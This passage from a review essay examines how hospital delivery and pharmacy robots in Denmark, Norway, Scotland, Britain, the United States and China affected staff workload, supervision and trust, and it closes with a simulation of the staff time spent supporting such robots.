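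Porters in Aabenraa also commonly pressed the stop button to keep robots away from the elevators. A robot would enter an elevator only if it was empty, and nobody else could then ride with it. So a motionless robot might be waiting its turn, stopped by a porter, or broken. When asked how anyone could trust the robots, the technician said that all he could do was set them up, take a chance and hope.

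The evidence from Aabenraa is thinner than that from the other hospitals. The building was under reconstruction and it was the summer holiday, so most of the robots were parked in their docks. Tornbjerg Eriksen relied mainly on 15 interviews and saw little of the robots at work.

### Quick repairs in Odense

Esben Hansen, the technical manager in Odense, had built the hospital's two sample robots by mounting cabinets on MiR bases. The older had been in use for four years and the newer for three weeks. Together they saved staff about eight kilometers of walking a day, or around two and a half hours. Hansen trained the laboratory staff, followed the robots on his phone and computers, and could look up each mission in a log. He had set the five-minute rule because he expected annoyed staff to stop using the robots.

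The robots still sometimes lost track of their position in the elevator, where there was no Wi-Fi. Hansen said that this could happen four times in one day and then not again for three weeks. Tornbjerg Eriksen was in Hansen's office when an alarm went off because a robot in the elevator could not find a path. Hansen took control of the elevator, brought it to a floor he knew, held the door open and sent the robot out. Then he checked the log to see what the robot had been doing and restarted the mission. He did all this from his chair and was pleased that he could eat candy at the same time. He said that he solved 95 percent of problems on his phone, sometimes from Italy.

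On another occasion, two laboratory employees could not open a robot's cabinet. They entered the code again and again, and when the robot suddenly drove off, one of them hit the emergency stop. The other knocked hard on the door. Finally they called Hansen, who gave them a reset code they had not known existed, and the door opened.

Hansen had the logs, the remote controls and the time to use them, so the laboratory staff did not need to work out what was wrong. Several of them mentioned a fault and immediately added that they would just call Esben. MiR also made the robots in Sønderborg, and someone there with similar tools and training might have been able to separate at least some of the technical faults from the porters' interference.

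The laboratory staff sent samples on ice and some urgent samples with a person rather than trust them to a robot. One employee explained that a robot that has just left can't be back in time for a sample that keeps for only half an hour. Another said that they didn't know where the robot would end up. The staff relied on the robots appropriately, using them for samples that could wait.

Hansen's monitoring was good at catching robots that had stopped, but it could miss harm from a robot that kept going. Several times, the hospital's mail carrier found her scooter knocked over and letters all over the floor. Witnesses told her that the smaller robot had done it. She complained to the children's department, where the robot started its trips, but nothing changed. When she saw Tornbjerg Eriksen following the robot, the mail carrier asked her for help. The scooter's footrest was too low for the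 robot's sensors to detect. Hansen had not heard about any of this, and once he knew, he immediately went to reprogram the route.

According to the dissertation, every staff member knew to contact Hansen. The mail carrier evidently didn't, perhaps because the robots did not work for her and she had never needed to learn how to use them. Another employee said that the two robots sometimes stopped face to face and asked each other to step aside, but begged the researcher not to tell Hansen, who thought the robots were so fantastic. Staff may keep problems from an overseer who is proud of a system, even one who is very quick to repair it.

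### Why Odense succeeded

Eriksen and Bodenhagen (2023), in *Understanding human-robot teamwork in the wild*, compared Odense with the earlier study in Sønderborg. They described two teams in Odense, Hansen with the robots and the laboratory staff with the robots, and found that the second depended heavily on the first. They attributed the robots' success to a clear division of responsibility, with simple tasks and instant troubleshooting, and to surroundings that suited both people and robots.

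The comparison cannot show how much each of these contributed, since Odense had all of them and Sønderborg had none. The robots in Odense also had an easier job, because they carried small samples in a cabinet and did not have to tow carts around corners. Nobody obviously opposed them, either. Tornbjerg Eriksen writes that the porters who used to transport the samples seemed content to give up the task because they had plenty of other work. However, her list of participants in Odense includes no porters, so this is only an impression.

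Two observations from outside the main comparison suggest that assigned responsibility is necessary for a robot to succeed but does not guarantee it. In Aabenraa, a named technician and fairly suitable surroundings were not enough, at least when the technician had other duties and nobody had explained the robots' behavior to the staff. In Odense, Hansen kept the robots out of the hospital's own basement, which had narrow corridors and fast trucks like the basement in Sønderborg. He had tested robots there and said that "it just doesn't work." If he was right, even a very attentive troubleshooter cannot make up for a bad route. The evidence is slight, since it comes from one hospital in the middle of a renovation and one manager's remark.

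It is also unclear whether another hospital could copy Odense by putting someone in charge. Hansen had built the robots, knew how to program them and enjoyed the work. A supervisor who got the job as an extra duty would probably be more like the technician in Aabenraa.

The study has further limitations. One researcher did all the fieldwork and most of the analysis, and two of the three hospitals belong to the same organization. She recruited people she met near the robots and others whom participants referred her to. This makes it easy to reach people with strong opinions, and people tend to refer a researcher to colleagues who share their views. In Odense, Hansen introduced her to the staff. She acknowledges that they associated her with him, though some still criticized the robots to her. The figure of eight out of 16 comes from one kitchen and is not an estimate for others.

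The studies also lack measurements. Tornbjerg Eriksen did not record how many minutes staff spent rescuing robots, a common omission. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* notes that researchers rarely treat the time staff spend supporting robots as a limited resource. Without such figures, we cannot say whether the robots in Sønderborg made more work for the kitchen than they saved, although half the staff acted as if they did.

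A trial run could have answered that question before the hospital committed itself, but Sønderborg did not hold one. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think a pilot might have revealed the problems with the corridors and the porters in time to make changes. It would have had to include the porters, because a test with only the kitchen staff would have left out the people who lost the most time. Hansen's informal test in Odense was enough to keep robots out of the basement.

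## Interviews across hospitals: who was consulted and who took on the supervision

Tornbjerg Eriksen's fieldwork began after the Danish hospitals had installed their robots, so it covers little about how the hospitals chose them or who had a chance to object. Lloyd and Payne asked about both in Norway and Scotland. In 2018 and 2019 they held 26 interviews with 34 people at five hospitals there. Fourteen managed or supervised logistics or the vehicles, ten were union representatives, six were porters or other service workers, and four were technicians. The researchers did not interview ward nurses as a group, so they learned more about working with the vehicles than about encountering them in corridors. The oldest fleet dated from 2006 and the two newest from 2015, so every hospital had at least three years of experience with them.

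### The decision to buy

Hospitals mostly buy guided vehicles when they put up a new building, because adapting an old one costs too much and disrupts the work. The people who plan and pay for buildings therefore make the choice. A technician in Norway recalled that the hospital director had wanted the place to be "state of the art". In Scotland, a union representative said a senior local politician had pushed for a "showcase".

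The new hospitals also had practical reasons for using the vehicles. Their corridors were much longer, partly because the hospitals had more single rooms and took in deliveries at one central point. Without the vehicles, they would have needed more porters, who would have had to push heavy carts farther. A Scottish facilities manager said nobody would last long pushing a tonne for a quarter of a mile.

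Unions took part in the discussions in both countries. Norway's collective agreement and Scotland's partnership agreement gave them a right to be involved and guaranteed that workers would stay employed. In Norway, unions joined the early planning automatically, although one union leader said the director had already decided on the vehicles. A regional union official from Scotland went with managers to see the vehicles at a Norwegian hospital, and the visit helped overcome the union's doubts. Another Scottish union officer said managers consulted the union but then tended to do what they wanted anyway.

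Lloyd and Payne conclude that the unions were consulted but did not share in the decision. The unions focused on fair treatment and on finding new posts for porters whose work the vehicles took over, and they succeeded. Interviewees estimated that without the vehicles, one Norwegian hospital would have needed about 15 more workers, a second Norwegian hospital 15 to 20, and one of the Scottish hospitals 30. Nobody was laid off, because the hospitals were expanding and had similar jobs to offer, though some older workers retired early or moved to another hospital.

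This guarantee may have done more for acceptance than the consultation, because it removed most of the reason to fear being replaced. The vehicles also eased the physical strain on porters. One former porter in Norway described coming home from the old job with sore shoulders and having to lie down. At another Norwegian hospital, managers said that absence among logistics porters had fallen from 19 to 8 percent. The vehicles probably explain only part of that drop, since they arrived along with new buildings and other changes, and some of the workers who found the old job hardest may have left.

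Lloyd and Payne report nothing like the sabotage in the Danish basement. Unlike the Danish porters, the porters in their study had lighter work because of the vehicles, and they kept their jobs. However, most interviewees ran the vehicles or represented staff, and neither group would be eager to tell a visitor about sabotage.

The unions paid less attention to how the remaining work would be divided. At one Norwegian hospital, managers split the porters' varied job in two. Some porters became service assistants, who look after supplies on the wards, and mostly liked the change. Others now only moved patients. A union representative complained that he used to drive a truck, collect garbage, deliver food and work with patients, and now walked 25 kilometers a day. The vehicles took over some of the tasks that had made the old job varied, though they did not directly cause the change. The union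 raised the matter only after the problems appeared.

Managers did not follow up on the decision very closely either. None of the five hospitals had worked out whether the vehicles saved money. One Scottish manager said the hospital had compared the cost with that of extra porters at the beginning but not since. The logistics manager at the Norwegian hospital with the oldest fleet was not sure the hospital would choose the vehicles again. Getting a system to work properly typically took two to three years, and at one hospital it took nearly four. Even after that, a software update to an elevator could stop it from communicating with the vehicles.

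### Who watches the vehicles

The control room operators at the Norwegian hospitals earned more than porters and needed no qualifications. Some were former porters and others were new recruits. They often worked alone, watching for vehicles that were about to stop or block each other.

The Scottish hospitals added supervision of the vehicles to existing jobs. Line managers and supervisors took on most of it. Some porters also learned to monitor the vehicles but stayed on the same pay grade. At the hospital where a private contractor ran the vehicles, six porters trained for this over two or three weeks. The other Scottish hospital paid the manufacturer a considerable amount to do all but the most basic maintenance.

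It is hard to judge which arrangement worked better, because the Scottish vehicles had their own tunnels and elevators. A service manager there said the vehicles seldom stopped and needed little watching. A supervisor with other duties might manage well under those conditions but badly in a Norwegian corridor, where people keep leaving things in the way.

In *Digital skills in context*, Lloyd and Payne (2022) looked at what this work demands. They compared the hospitals with five food and drink factories in Norway and the UK, drawing on 74 interviews in all. A hospital operator needed only two to four weeks to learn the job. Restarting a stopped vehicle meant following a few prompts on a menu. Lloyd and Payne liken the simplest tasks, such as scanning a cart so that the vehicle knows where to take it, to using a ticket machine.

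At a confectionery factory, by contrast, an experienced worker could learn to run a robotic line within a week, while a new recruit took two years to become fully trained. The recruit had no trouble with the screen. Learning how the sweets should look, feel and taste took longest, and until then the recruit could not tell when to adjust the machine.

Hospital operators have less of this to learn, since a cart has either arrived or it hasn't. But some managers thought operators also needed to understand how goods move through the building, so that they would ask why a wagon was empty or why everything had stopped. Operators learned to handle occasional faults over a longer period, by trial and error. The two to four weeks therefore cover the common stops, and an operator with a month's experience may not have seen the rarer ones.

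The clearest case of a union affecting who supervised a machine comes from a Norwegian drinks factory. When the factory installed a robotic picking system, the union persuaded managers to retrain the existing operators to supervise it rather than give the job to technicians. This kept the more demanding work open to people who had previously packed by hand. Some learned it quickly, but a human resources manager said others still could not do it after nine months. Lloyd and Payne found no similar negotiation in the hospitals. They attribute the Norwegian operators' independence mainly to high wages, strong national unions and a general expectation that workers can manage without close supervision.

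### The pharmacy assistants without a password

The guided vehicles mostly left people's standing at work unchanged, but a dispensing robot in two British hospital pharmacies altered it. For *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (2011), Barrett and colleagues observed the pharmacies for 20 days and held 41 interviews. The robot was a set of large cabinets in which a mechanical arm stored boxes of medicine and fetched them on request. Although it did not travel around the hospital, it is a useful comparison because three occupations depended on it and only two of them had helped to plan it.

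Pharmacists check prescriptions and are the most senior of the three groups. Technicians, who have at least two years of training, used to pick medicines from the shelves. Assistants, who need no training before they start, stocked the shelves and filled orders for the wards. The pharmacists and technicians visited the manufacturer together and met for months to discuss how the robot should work. Nobody consulted the assistants, although they would be loading it.

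The arm could handle only one box at a time, so the robot's software ranked the requests. With advice from the pharmacists and technicians, it put medicines for waiting patients first, orders for the wards second and loading last. Around noon, when the clinics sent down many patients, the assistants had to wait while boxes piled up behind the robot on trolleys and on the floor. To work around this, one pharmacy had an assistant start at 7 a.m. instead of 9, and the other moved its stock delivery to the early morning.

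The next change also disadvantaged the assistants. A technician complained that an assistant had ordered 40 packs of eye ointment for a clinic, which kept the robot's arm busy for minutes while patients waited. A pharmacist and the chief technician reprogrammed the robot to refuse orders for more than nine of the same item. Patients got their medicines sooner, but the assistants went back to collecting large orders by hand.

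When the arm jammed, the assistant at the back was usually the first to see it, but assistants didn't have the password that technicians used to clear jams. Once, an assistant who had already called for help five times that day walked to the front to fetch a technician, who nudged a box into place within seconds and left. Another assistant said that the passwords made her feel like "a second-class citizen", and that the assistants were perfectly capable of learning to clear jams.

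Because of the passwords, the person who could see a fault was not the person allowed to correct it. This restriction made every jam last longer and had no obvious safety reason, at least when a box was just slightly out of position. An organization makes a similar choice when it decides which employees may stop or correct an AI agent.

The technicians took courses and became the robot's caretakers. They felt their work had become more professional, and one pharmacist said the pharmacy would be stuck without the chief technician. The pharmacists had more time for research and patients on the wards, so they did not mind depending on the technicians.

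Some months later the robot began occasionally delivering the wrong medicine. The errors came with a new conveyor belt that let assistants load up to 60 boxes in one go. To Barrett and colleagues, the cause appeared to be in the robot's digital system. Pharmacists and technicians assumed the robot couldn't get it wrong, and stood over the assistants to watch them load. They noticed that loading was harder than it looked, but nobody had found the cause of the errors by the end of the fieldwork.

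The pharmacy staff suspected the people rather than the robot. If the robot was at fault, they over-relied on it, and the assistants had to work under observation as a result. The groups with the most say in the pharmacy had chosen the robot and benefited from it, which may have made them slower to suspect it. In the Danish basement, by contrast, the kitchen staff lost trust in the robots whatever had caused the trouble.

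The robot was a success by the hospital's own measures, because the pharmacies became more efficient and made fewer errors overall. Those measures did not include the assistants' extra work, and a pharmacy manager admitted that in their enthusiasm "we forgot about them". The manager also said that nobody had hurried to get a chute working for the assistants, because the lack of one did not affect the people at the front.

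Both pharmacies belonged to the same health organization, so they count as roughly one case. The first had agreed to develop a research program in exchange for a lower price on its robot, and the study gained access during this arrangement. The researchers' account does not read as promotional, though such a deal could bias them in the robot's favor.

### How often other studies report the same

The review by Rasmussen and colleagues gives some idea of how widespread these problems are. They searched one database in May 2023, found 501 articles and kept 40 that dealt with hospital employees' experiences or views of robots. They then grouped the findings into seven barriers and seven things that help, and rated how much confidence each finding deserves. The ones that matter most here are these:

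| Finding | Studies (of 40) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robots complicated the distribution of roles and responsibility | 6 | High |
| Staff were dissatisfied with how little use the robots were | 10 | High |
| Robots increased workload and errors | 5 | High |
| Staff found robots unreliable and were uncomfortable using them | 2 | Low |
| Scepticism fell once staff knew the robot | 9 | High |
| Experience with robots reduced fear of replacement | 2 | Low |

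The ratings follow GRADE-CERQual, a method for assessing findings from interviews and observations. Reviewers judge how well researchers carried out the studies, how closely the finding fits the data, whether there is enough data, and whether the settings match the reviewers' question. A high rating means the finding is probably a reasonably accurate description of something that happens. The rating doesn't measure how often it happens or how much it matters.

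The finding that robots are unreliable got a low rating, probably because only two of the 40 studies contributed to it. This does not mean that robots are reliable. The ratings are also a little hard to follow. Two findings each rest on two studies, and the reviewers had no concerns about either, yet one was rated moderate and the other low.

The count of six studies on responsibility also doesn't show how common the problem is. A study of whether nurses like a robot's touchscreen may not cover who is responsible for the robot, but it still counts among the 34 that did not report the problem. Not all six concern machines like the ones in this comparison. One is a survey of nurse managers in Turkey about "robot nurses", one is a review of medical robots during the pandemic, and one is about automated surgery. The other three are about the pharmacy robot that Barrett and colleagues studied,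 robots in a Danish hospital, and robots that delivered medicines to intensive care units.

Only half of the evidence on responsibility comes from robots that store or carry goods. The review's 40 sources also include the study of the talking vehicles at St. Olavs and Lloyd and Payne's article on skills. Nine of the 40 are reviews, so some studies may be counted twice. The review therefore shows that researchers in several countries have run into the same problems, but it is not a second, independent body of evidence.

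The intensive care study appears under all three main headings. Its nurses found the robots less useful than expected and had to take on new tasks, but still became less sceptical over time. Four studies, including this one, suggest that staff will put up with inconvenience if a robot is useful enough. The reviewers rated this finding as moderate.

Most of the studies come from rich countries and concentrate on nurses. Rasmussen and colleagues say the material was too uneven to compare occupations. This is unfortunate, because the findings from the pharmacies and the Danish basement suggest that how much workers like a robot depends on their job.

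### Moxi at MultiCare

MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington State, introduced its first four Moxi robots in May 2023 at Tacoma General and a neighboring children's hospital. Its announcement, published in The Suburban Times as *MultiCare welcomes Moxi the robot at Puget Sound area hospitals* (2023), cited staff shortages. June Altaras, the executive in charge of nursing, said that nurses spent a significant part of the day fetching supplies. According to Seattle Met, Diligent Robotics offered the robots as a subscription priced by use, and the lower upfront cost appealed to Altaras. The subscription included human handlers, who used repurposed PlayStation controllers to help the robots in emergencies.

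MultiCare eventually had 14 Moxi robots in five hospitals. The vendor's staff came with the service, so it was clear from the start who would supervise the robots. But nurses told Proof News that the robots needed far more help than an occasional rescue. At Good Samaritan Hospital, Moxi lost its way, could not tell which elevator to take and spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. Bobbi Nodell, of the state nurses' union, writes in *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* (2026), a mock obituary for the union's newsletter, that the robots needed an escort between floors and never saved a meaningful amount of time.

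Nurses at Good Samaritan decided not to give Moxi blood samples. They feared it would get lost and deliver them too late for the laboratory to use, and a critically ill patient would have to give blood again. Laboratory staff in Odense had held back only some of their samples, but the decision at Good Samaritan left Moxi with little useful work. The hospital already had pneumatic tubes, which carry small items between floors by air pressure. Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, replied that Moxi can carry bulkier loads and make trips with several stops, which tubes cannot do.

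The nurses also dressed the robot in a wig, considered putting it in a union T-shirt, and had it carry snacks. One nurse said they sent candy to other floors with Moxi more often than anything else. A robot's log may not show whether a bag held candy or medicine, which is a reason to be careful with manufacturers' published totals of completed tasks.

Moxi also arrived at a bad time. Ruth Gelbach, a nurse at Good Samaritan, said it came during contract negotiations, when nurses were asking the hospital to hire people to cover their breaks. To Gelbach, management seemed to be saying that "the robots were worth spending money on; the nurses weren't." MultiCare did not publish what it paid. Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent in January 2026, expects revenue of $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital.

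The union's executive director, David Keepnews, said in the Washington State Nurses Association's *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day* that the union was not opposed to the Moxi robot in principle, but objected to MultiCare bringing in technology without involving nurses. In Seattle Met's *The Hospital Robots among Us* (2023), Nodell compared this to Boeing leaving major decisions about aircraft to people with business degrees.

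Good Samaritan gave up its robots in 2024 and Tacoma General in 2025. MultiCare's spokesperson, Scott Thompson, told Proof News that MultiCare had brought in Moxi to support its nurses and had learned a great deal about what worked and what needed adjusting. He also said the cost did not match how much staff used the robots, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Thomaz called MultiCare an important early partner that had helped the company improve how Moxi handles elevators, and hoped to work with it again.

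In Busick and Jackson's *More Than a Helper*, two MultiCare executives wrote warmly about the Moxi robots at Deaconess Hospital in Spokane, but they were describing their own organization's project during its dispute with the union. Proof News interviewed a small group of nurses, some of whom spoke anonymously. Stephanie Jesso, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, found 19 people on Reddit who had worked with Moxi, and all of them were negative, but satisfied nurses have less reason to post. The account nurses gave Proof News is credible because management agreed with its central point, that staff hardly used the robots.

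Consulting the nurses would not have made Moxi able to use an elevator, but they could have told MultiCare before it signed up that they already had tubes for small items, and that losing a blood sample would be worse than having a nurse walk it over. MultiCare might then have tried the robots on bulky supplies first, or decided against using them. Consultation could also have made the robots less of a symbol. The Scottish union official who visited a working system in Norway had at least seen what members were getting, and those members knew that their jobs were safe.

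### Hospitals that kept their robots

Other hospitals kept Moxi. Its users in 2026 included Northwestern Medicine in Illinois, ChristianaCare in Delaware, Rochester General in New York State and Children's Hospital Los Angeles. ChristianaCare's robots were still mapping the floors at the time of WHYY's *'I'm mesmerized'*. But there is much more public detail on why MultiCare gave up the robots than on why these hospitals kept them.

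*Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (Catholic Health Association, 2023) offers the best clue, from MacNeal Hospital near Chicago. Two Moxi robots there carried portable heart monitors between patients' rooms and a central station, and fetched supplies and medicines. Nurse manager Jennifer Moore said that deliveries usually came within ten minutes, and that Moxi solved "a problem I don't think we realized we had". Heart monitors don't spoil if they are delayed, so MacNeal was asking less of Moxi than a hospital that uses it to move blood samples. Moore spoke as a manager, about half a year into a trial, so we can't tell from her praise whether the hospital still has the robots or what the nurses on the ward thought.

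The TUG has a longer record at Mercy Hospital Jefferson in Missouri, which by February 2023 had used the robots for five years. Its six TUGs had covered 5,500 miles in the previous year, and its parent organization had just begun to introduce them at seven more hospitals. Pharmacist Rachel Handrahan doubted at first that the robots would work, but later kept two of them busy day and night and liked them "way more than I ever thought I would".

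Handrahan's change of mind looks like the familiarity effect in the review, but familiarity was not the only cause. Handrahan could use a desktop computer to see where each robot was, look through its cameras and check who had opened which compartment. If nobody came to collect a delivery, the robot waited up to ten minutes and then drove on to its next stop. The kitchen workers in Sønderborg had far less information, and after four years half of them still did some of the robots' work.

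Acceptance can also appear to grow because the robot gets better. The Norwegian and Scottish hospitals needed years to make elevators, doors and wireless networks work with their vehicles, so a porter who disliked the system in its first year and praised it in its fifth was, in effect, judging a different system. Rasmussen and colleagues count Lloyd and Payne's article on skills among nine studies showing that scepticism fades, but the article mainly describes how workers learned to use the machines and did not follow the same workers' attitudes over time.

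Interviews may also miss the people who never come to like a robot. Some older workers in Norway and Scotland found the prospect of using a computer daunting and retired early or changed jobs before anyone interviewed them. Interviews can miss whole hospitals too. A journalist who visits a hospital that has had a robot for five years will find people who have got used to it, because a hospital whose staff had not would probably have sent it back.

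Diligent Robotics first showed a second version of Moxi in October 2025, according to The Robot Report, two months after MultiCare gave up its robots at Tacoma General. The company says five years of work in hospitals shaped the new design. If the new version can find the right elevator, nurses may trust it to deliver more than candy. A hospital would need to ask the same nurses before and after the change, including any who had left, and record what the company repaired in between, to find out whether the nurses had changed their minds or just received a better robot.

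## Measurements and a simulation: how much staff time a robot uses

The researchers in the hospitals described so far did not time the help that staff gave the robots. To judge whether a robot relieves staff, a hospital needs to know the released staff time. This is the time staff would have spent on a delivery by hand minus the time they spend supporting the robot, including walking to it. If a nurse would have taken ten minutes to fetch a medicine, and colleagues spend four minutes on the robot that fetches it, the robot releases six minutes of staff time.

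### Savings that leave out support

The savings that hospitals announce can be hard to reconcile with what the robots did. Children's Hospital Association's *Health Care Robots* (2023) reports that Moxi traveled a little over 35 miles in its first two months at Children's Hospital Los Angeles and saved staff 426 hours. Walking 35 miles at three miles an hour takes about 12 hours, so the hospital must have counted much more than walking time.

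The American Nurses Association reports that Moxi made nearly 10,000 deliveries at ChristianaCare between April and November 2022 and saved nearly 5,000 hours, or about half an hour per delivery. That could be right if each delivery replaced a trip to the pharmacy and a wait at the counter. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* estimates that the median route at a large German hospital takes a person about 7.5 minutes, or 15 minutes there and back.

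Forecasts can contain the same omission. Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing*, recorded what nurses carried at two clinics in rural Bavaria. They valued the time spent on meals and drinks at about €9,600 a year, and calculated that two robots costing a total of €30,000 would pay for themselves in 3.13 years. That figure is €30,000 divided by €9,600, so it assumes that the robots would save all of this time and need no help. If staff spent half of the saved time supporting the robots, payback would take more than six years.

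Some comparisons also lack a measured starting point. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) cites a pilot in which Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than manual delivery, but the manual times came from staff reports, which may be too high if people remember the slow deliveries best. The review *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* (2026) calls the evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories sparse, with much of it coming from pilots or vendor-led case studies. Yet it treats Moxi's 1.25 million reported deliveries as a sign that the robot works well.

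### Deployments with measurements

*Determining the feasibility of robotic courier medication delivery in a hospital setting* (Kirschling, Rough and Ludwig, 2009) reports a 125-day pharmacy trial of a delivery robot on two units of a 471-bed academic hospital in the United States. The robot could have made 1,750 runs. Because of technical and practical difficulties, staff used it for only half of them, and 79 of those runs failed. It completed about 45 percent of the possible deliveries, although its official success rate, which covered only attempted runs, was 91 percent. The success rate rose to 95.6 percent in the last month.

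The robot was also slow. It reached about half the speed of a person with a cart in a clear hallway, but obstacles cut its average to about a quarter of the person's speed. Nobody has to walk with a working robot, so its slowness doesn't use staff time directly, but it does make people wait. In a later study of a ward robot, *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, nurses accepted slow delivery of ordinary items, but medicines called for more caution. In the pharmacy trial, satisfaction with deliveries was high when people made them and fell after the robot arrived. The hospital did not extend the system to other units.

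Manual delivery in that trial was an hourly round of the whole hospital, which took 32.6 minutes on average. The robot served only two units, so someone presumably still had to make the round for the others. Each robot run would then have saved only the stop at one unit, far less than half an hour. Counting each robot trip as if it replaced a whole manual round would overstate the time saved, even if the robot needed no help.

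The University of Maryland Medical Center had better results with TUGs that carried medicines from three small pharmacies to intensive care units. Summerfield, Seagull and colleagues (2011) combined the robots' electronic records with logs, interviews, observations and surveys in *Use of pharmacy delivery robots in intensive care units*. After the robots arrived, the pharmacies prepared orders faster and finished medicines spent less time waiting to leave. Nurses became more satisfied with the pharmacy and thought its deliveries were more reliable, but they did not find that orders, including urgent ones, came any sooner.

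The pharmacies also took less time to turn a faxed order into a label. A delivery robot can't print labels, so this gain must have come from technicians spending more time at their desks or from some other change. The surveys are also a weak basis for comparison because they had 23 responses from before the robots, 96 from after and 30 from two years later.

The savings and the work of supporting the robots involved different people. The robots' unreliability was a major problem for the technicians, who dealt with them, but not for the pharmacists, who had less to do with them. Teng, Ding and See (2022) report in *Use of Robots in Critical Care* that the hospital saved about $14,100 a year and that nurses had to sort and store the medicines. A calculation based only on the pharmacy's wages would leave out the nurses' work.

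The robot on the nuclear medicine ward had no direct effect on nurses' walking or stress because it had too little to do. The ward is in Munich, and its patients stay isolated in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment because they are radioactive. Warmbein, Sehn and their colleagues (2025) gave the patients a phone app for requests. If a patient asked for water, a towel, a cool pack or a toothbrush, the app sent the request to JEEVES, a robot originally built as a moving hotel minibar.

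Over seven months, observers followed one nurse per shift during selected weeks and recorded 3,444 walks, and staff filled in 172 questionnaires about their workload. The nurses' radiation dose showed no significant change. Walks became shorter in the later months, but the difference was significant only when compared with the month when the ward had the app without the robot, not when compared with the month before either was introduced.

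Two thirds of the nurses' walks were under ten meters, and a robot is little use for those. Long walks made up 15 percent of the total but an estimated 39 percent of the distance. Patients made 657 requests in the six months the app was in use, about 490 of them for services such as drinks and towels. Even if JEEVES had handled all the service requests, it would have made fewer than three deliveries a day.

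The manufacturer kept operators on the ward for nine or ten hours a day, six days a week, until the last month, when they stepped in only in an emergency. Ward staff also had to explain the technology to patients and set up the app. The measurements of how far nurses walked don't account for the operators' time. During the trial, at least, the robot may have used more human time than it saved, though a permanent installation would not need operators standing by all day.

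The most favorable recent figures come from a hospital in Qingdao, China, where a central pharmacy prepares about 3,500 infusion bags a day. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, compared three months before the pharmacy introduced delivery robots and other new equipment with three months after. The time needed to deliver the same quantity of infusions fell from 103 minutes to 70. With the same seven logistics workers, the pharmacy went from serving 20 wards to serving 40, and the robots ran without incident in those last three months.

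The robots probably account for some of the improvement, but the pharmacy made several other changes at the same time. It bought a labeling machine, improved the software that sorts bags by ward, retrained everyone and introduced rewards and penalties tied to performance. The 70 minutes are elapsed time, so they do not show how long nurses spent emptying the robots.

The job suited a robot well because the bags leave one room in nine batches a day, already packed by ward, and a robot carries boxes for four wards at once. Staff can therefore move many bags with one loading and one unloading, and nurses can check on a computer when a batch will arrive. Sending a single blood sample to the laboratory by robot takes nearly as much help from a nurse's colleagues as sending a batch of bags.

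### A hospital on a computer

None of these trials separated the time staff saved from the time they spent supporting the robots. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, the engineers Krzysztof Siwek and Aleksandra Świetlicka separated the two with a computer simulation in which each minute a worker spends helping a robot is unavailable for other work.

The simulation uses a detailed map of the routes at the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany and 33,079 transport requests that the hospital recorded on 92 days. For each simulated day, the program picks a recorded day at random and replays its requests, about 360 on average, with their real times, starting points and destinations.

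The researchers had to assume nearly everything else. The records don't show what people carried, so the program labels 40 percent of requests as specimens, 30 percent as medicines, 20 percent as supplies and 10 percent as instruments. Specimens have to arrive within 25 minutes, while supplies may take two hours. The hospital has 62 transporters over three shifts, who walk at 72 meters a minute, and two robots, which drive at 54. Other duties make staff unavailable for 0, 40 or 80 percent of each half hour.

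The simulated robots are assumed to move faster than the one in the 2009 pharmacy trial, which averaged about 15 meters a minute. The simulated staff are also unusually helpful. They answer every call as soon as they are free, and an interruption has no effect on them beyond the minutes it takes. The Danish kitchen workers, by contrast, sometimes left a stopped robot until the next day.

Siwek and Świetlicka tested three ways of staffing the robots. In one, the transporters do all the loading and unloading. In another, an additional worker at each of 95 locations does it. In a mixed version, transporters load the robots and the local workers unload them. They ran each dispatch rule under 18 combinations of staffing, availability and delay in reporting where workers were.

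An earlier simulation by the same two engineers shows why support work should be on someone's schedule. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, two robots reduced late deliveries in nearly 99 percent of comparisons when supporting them took no worker's time. When the simulation assigned that support to the transporters, every fleet it tested had more late deliveries than people working alone. The two experiments had different staffing levels, so support may not explain the whole reversal.

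### One delivery in minutes

The model's assumptions make it possible to work out released staff time for a single trip. Take a blood sample that has to travel 400 meters on one floor. Someone must walk to the sample and pick it up or load it whether a person or a robot carries it, and someone must receive it at the other end. These times cancel out, which leaves the following:

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
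| Carrying the sample 400 m at 72 m a minute (saved) | 5.56 |
| Coordinating with the robot, on average | 2.09 |
| Recovering it from faults: a 2% chance of 12 minutes | 0.24 |
| Cleaning it afterward | 2.00 |
| Left over | 1.23 |

Someone also has to come and receive the sample from the robot, whereas a human carrier is already there. A person walks about 88 meters in the remaining 1.23 minutes. If the receiving worker has to walk farther than that, the delivery uses more staff time than it saves. The limit is shorter if a different person has to come and clean the robot.

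If a worker is already waiting at the destination, the robot starts to save staff time only when a specimen travels at least 312 meters on one floor, which is longer than the median Freiburg route of 298 meters. The robot saves more time with medicines because the model includes no cleaning after they are delivered. On the same 400-meter trip, a worker receiving medicines could walk about 230 meters before the time saved fell to zero.

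Most real trips are more complicated, since 88 percent of the Freiburg routes involve an elevator. If the destination is two floors away, a robot saves the human carrier another 2.7 minutes of riding, plus any wait for the elevator. But if the person receiving the sample also has to take an elevator to meet the robot, most or all of that gain is lost.

Across all conditions, the rule that took support into account freed about 4.6 minutes of staff time per trip, less than a sixth of the half hour reported for ChristianaCare. The hospitals and errands differ, so the ChristianaCare figure could still be right, but the gap shows how much estimated savings depend on what a hospital assumes about the trip the robot replaced.

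### Why robots need help at busy moments

For each request, the simulated dispatcher chooses between a transporter and an idle robot. Under the support-aware rule, it forecasts how each choice would affect all the waiting requests, including the time workers would spend on robots, and picks the one with the least expected lateness. Siwek and Świetlicka measure lateness in minutes past the deadline, count each late minute four times for specimens, and average over all requests.

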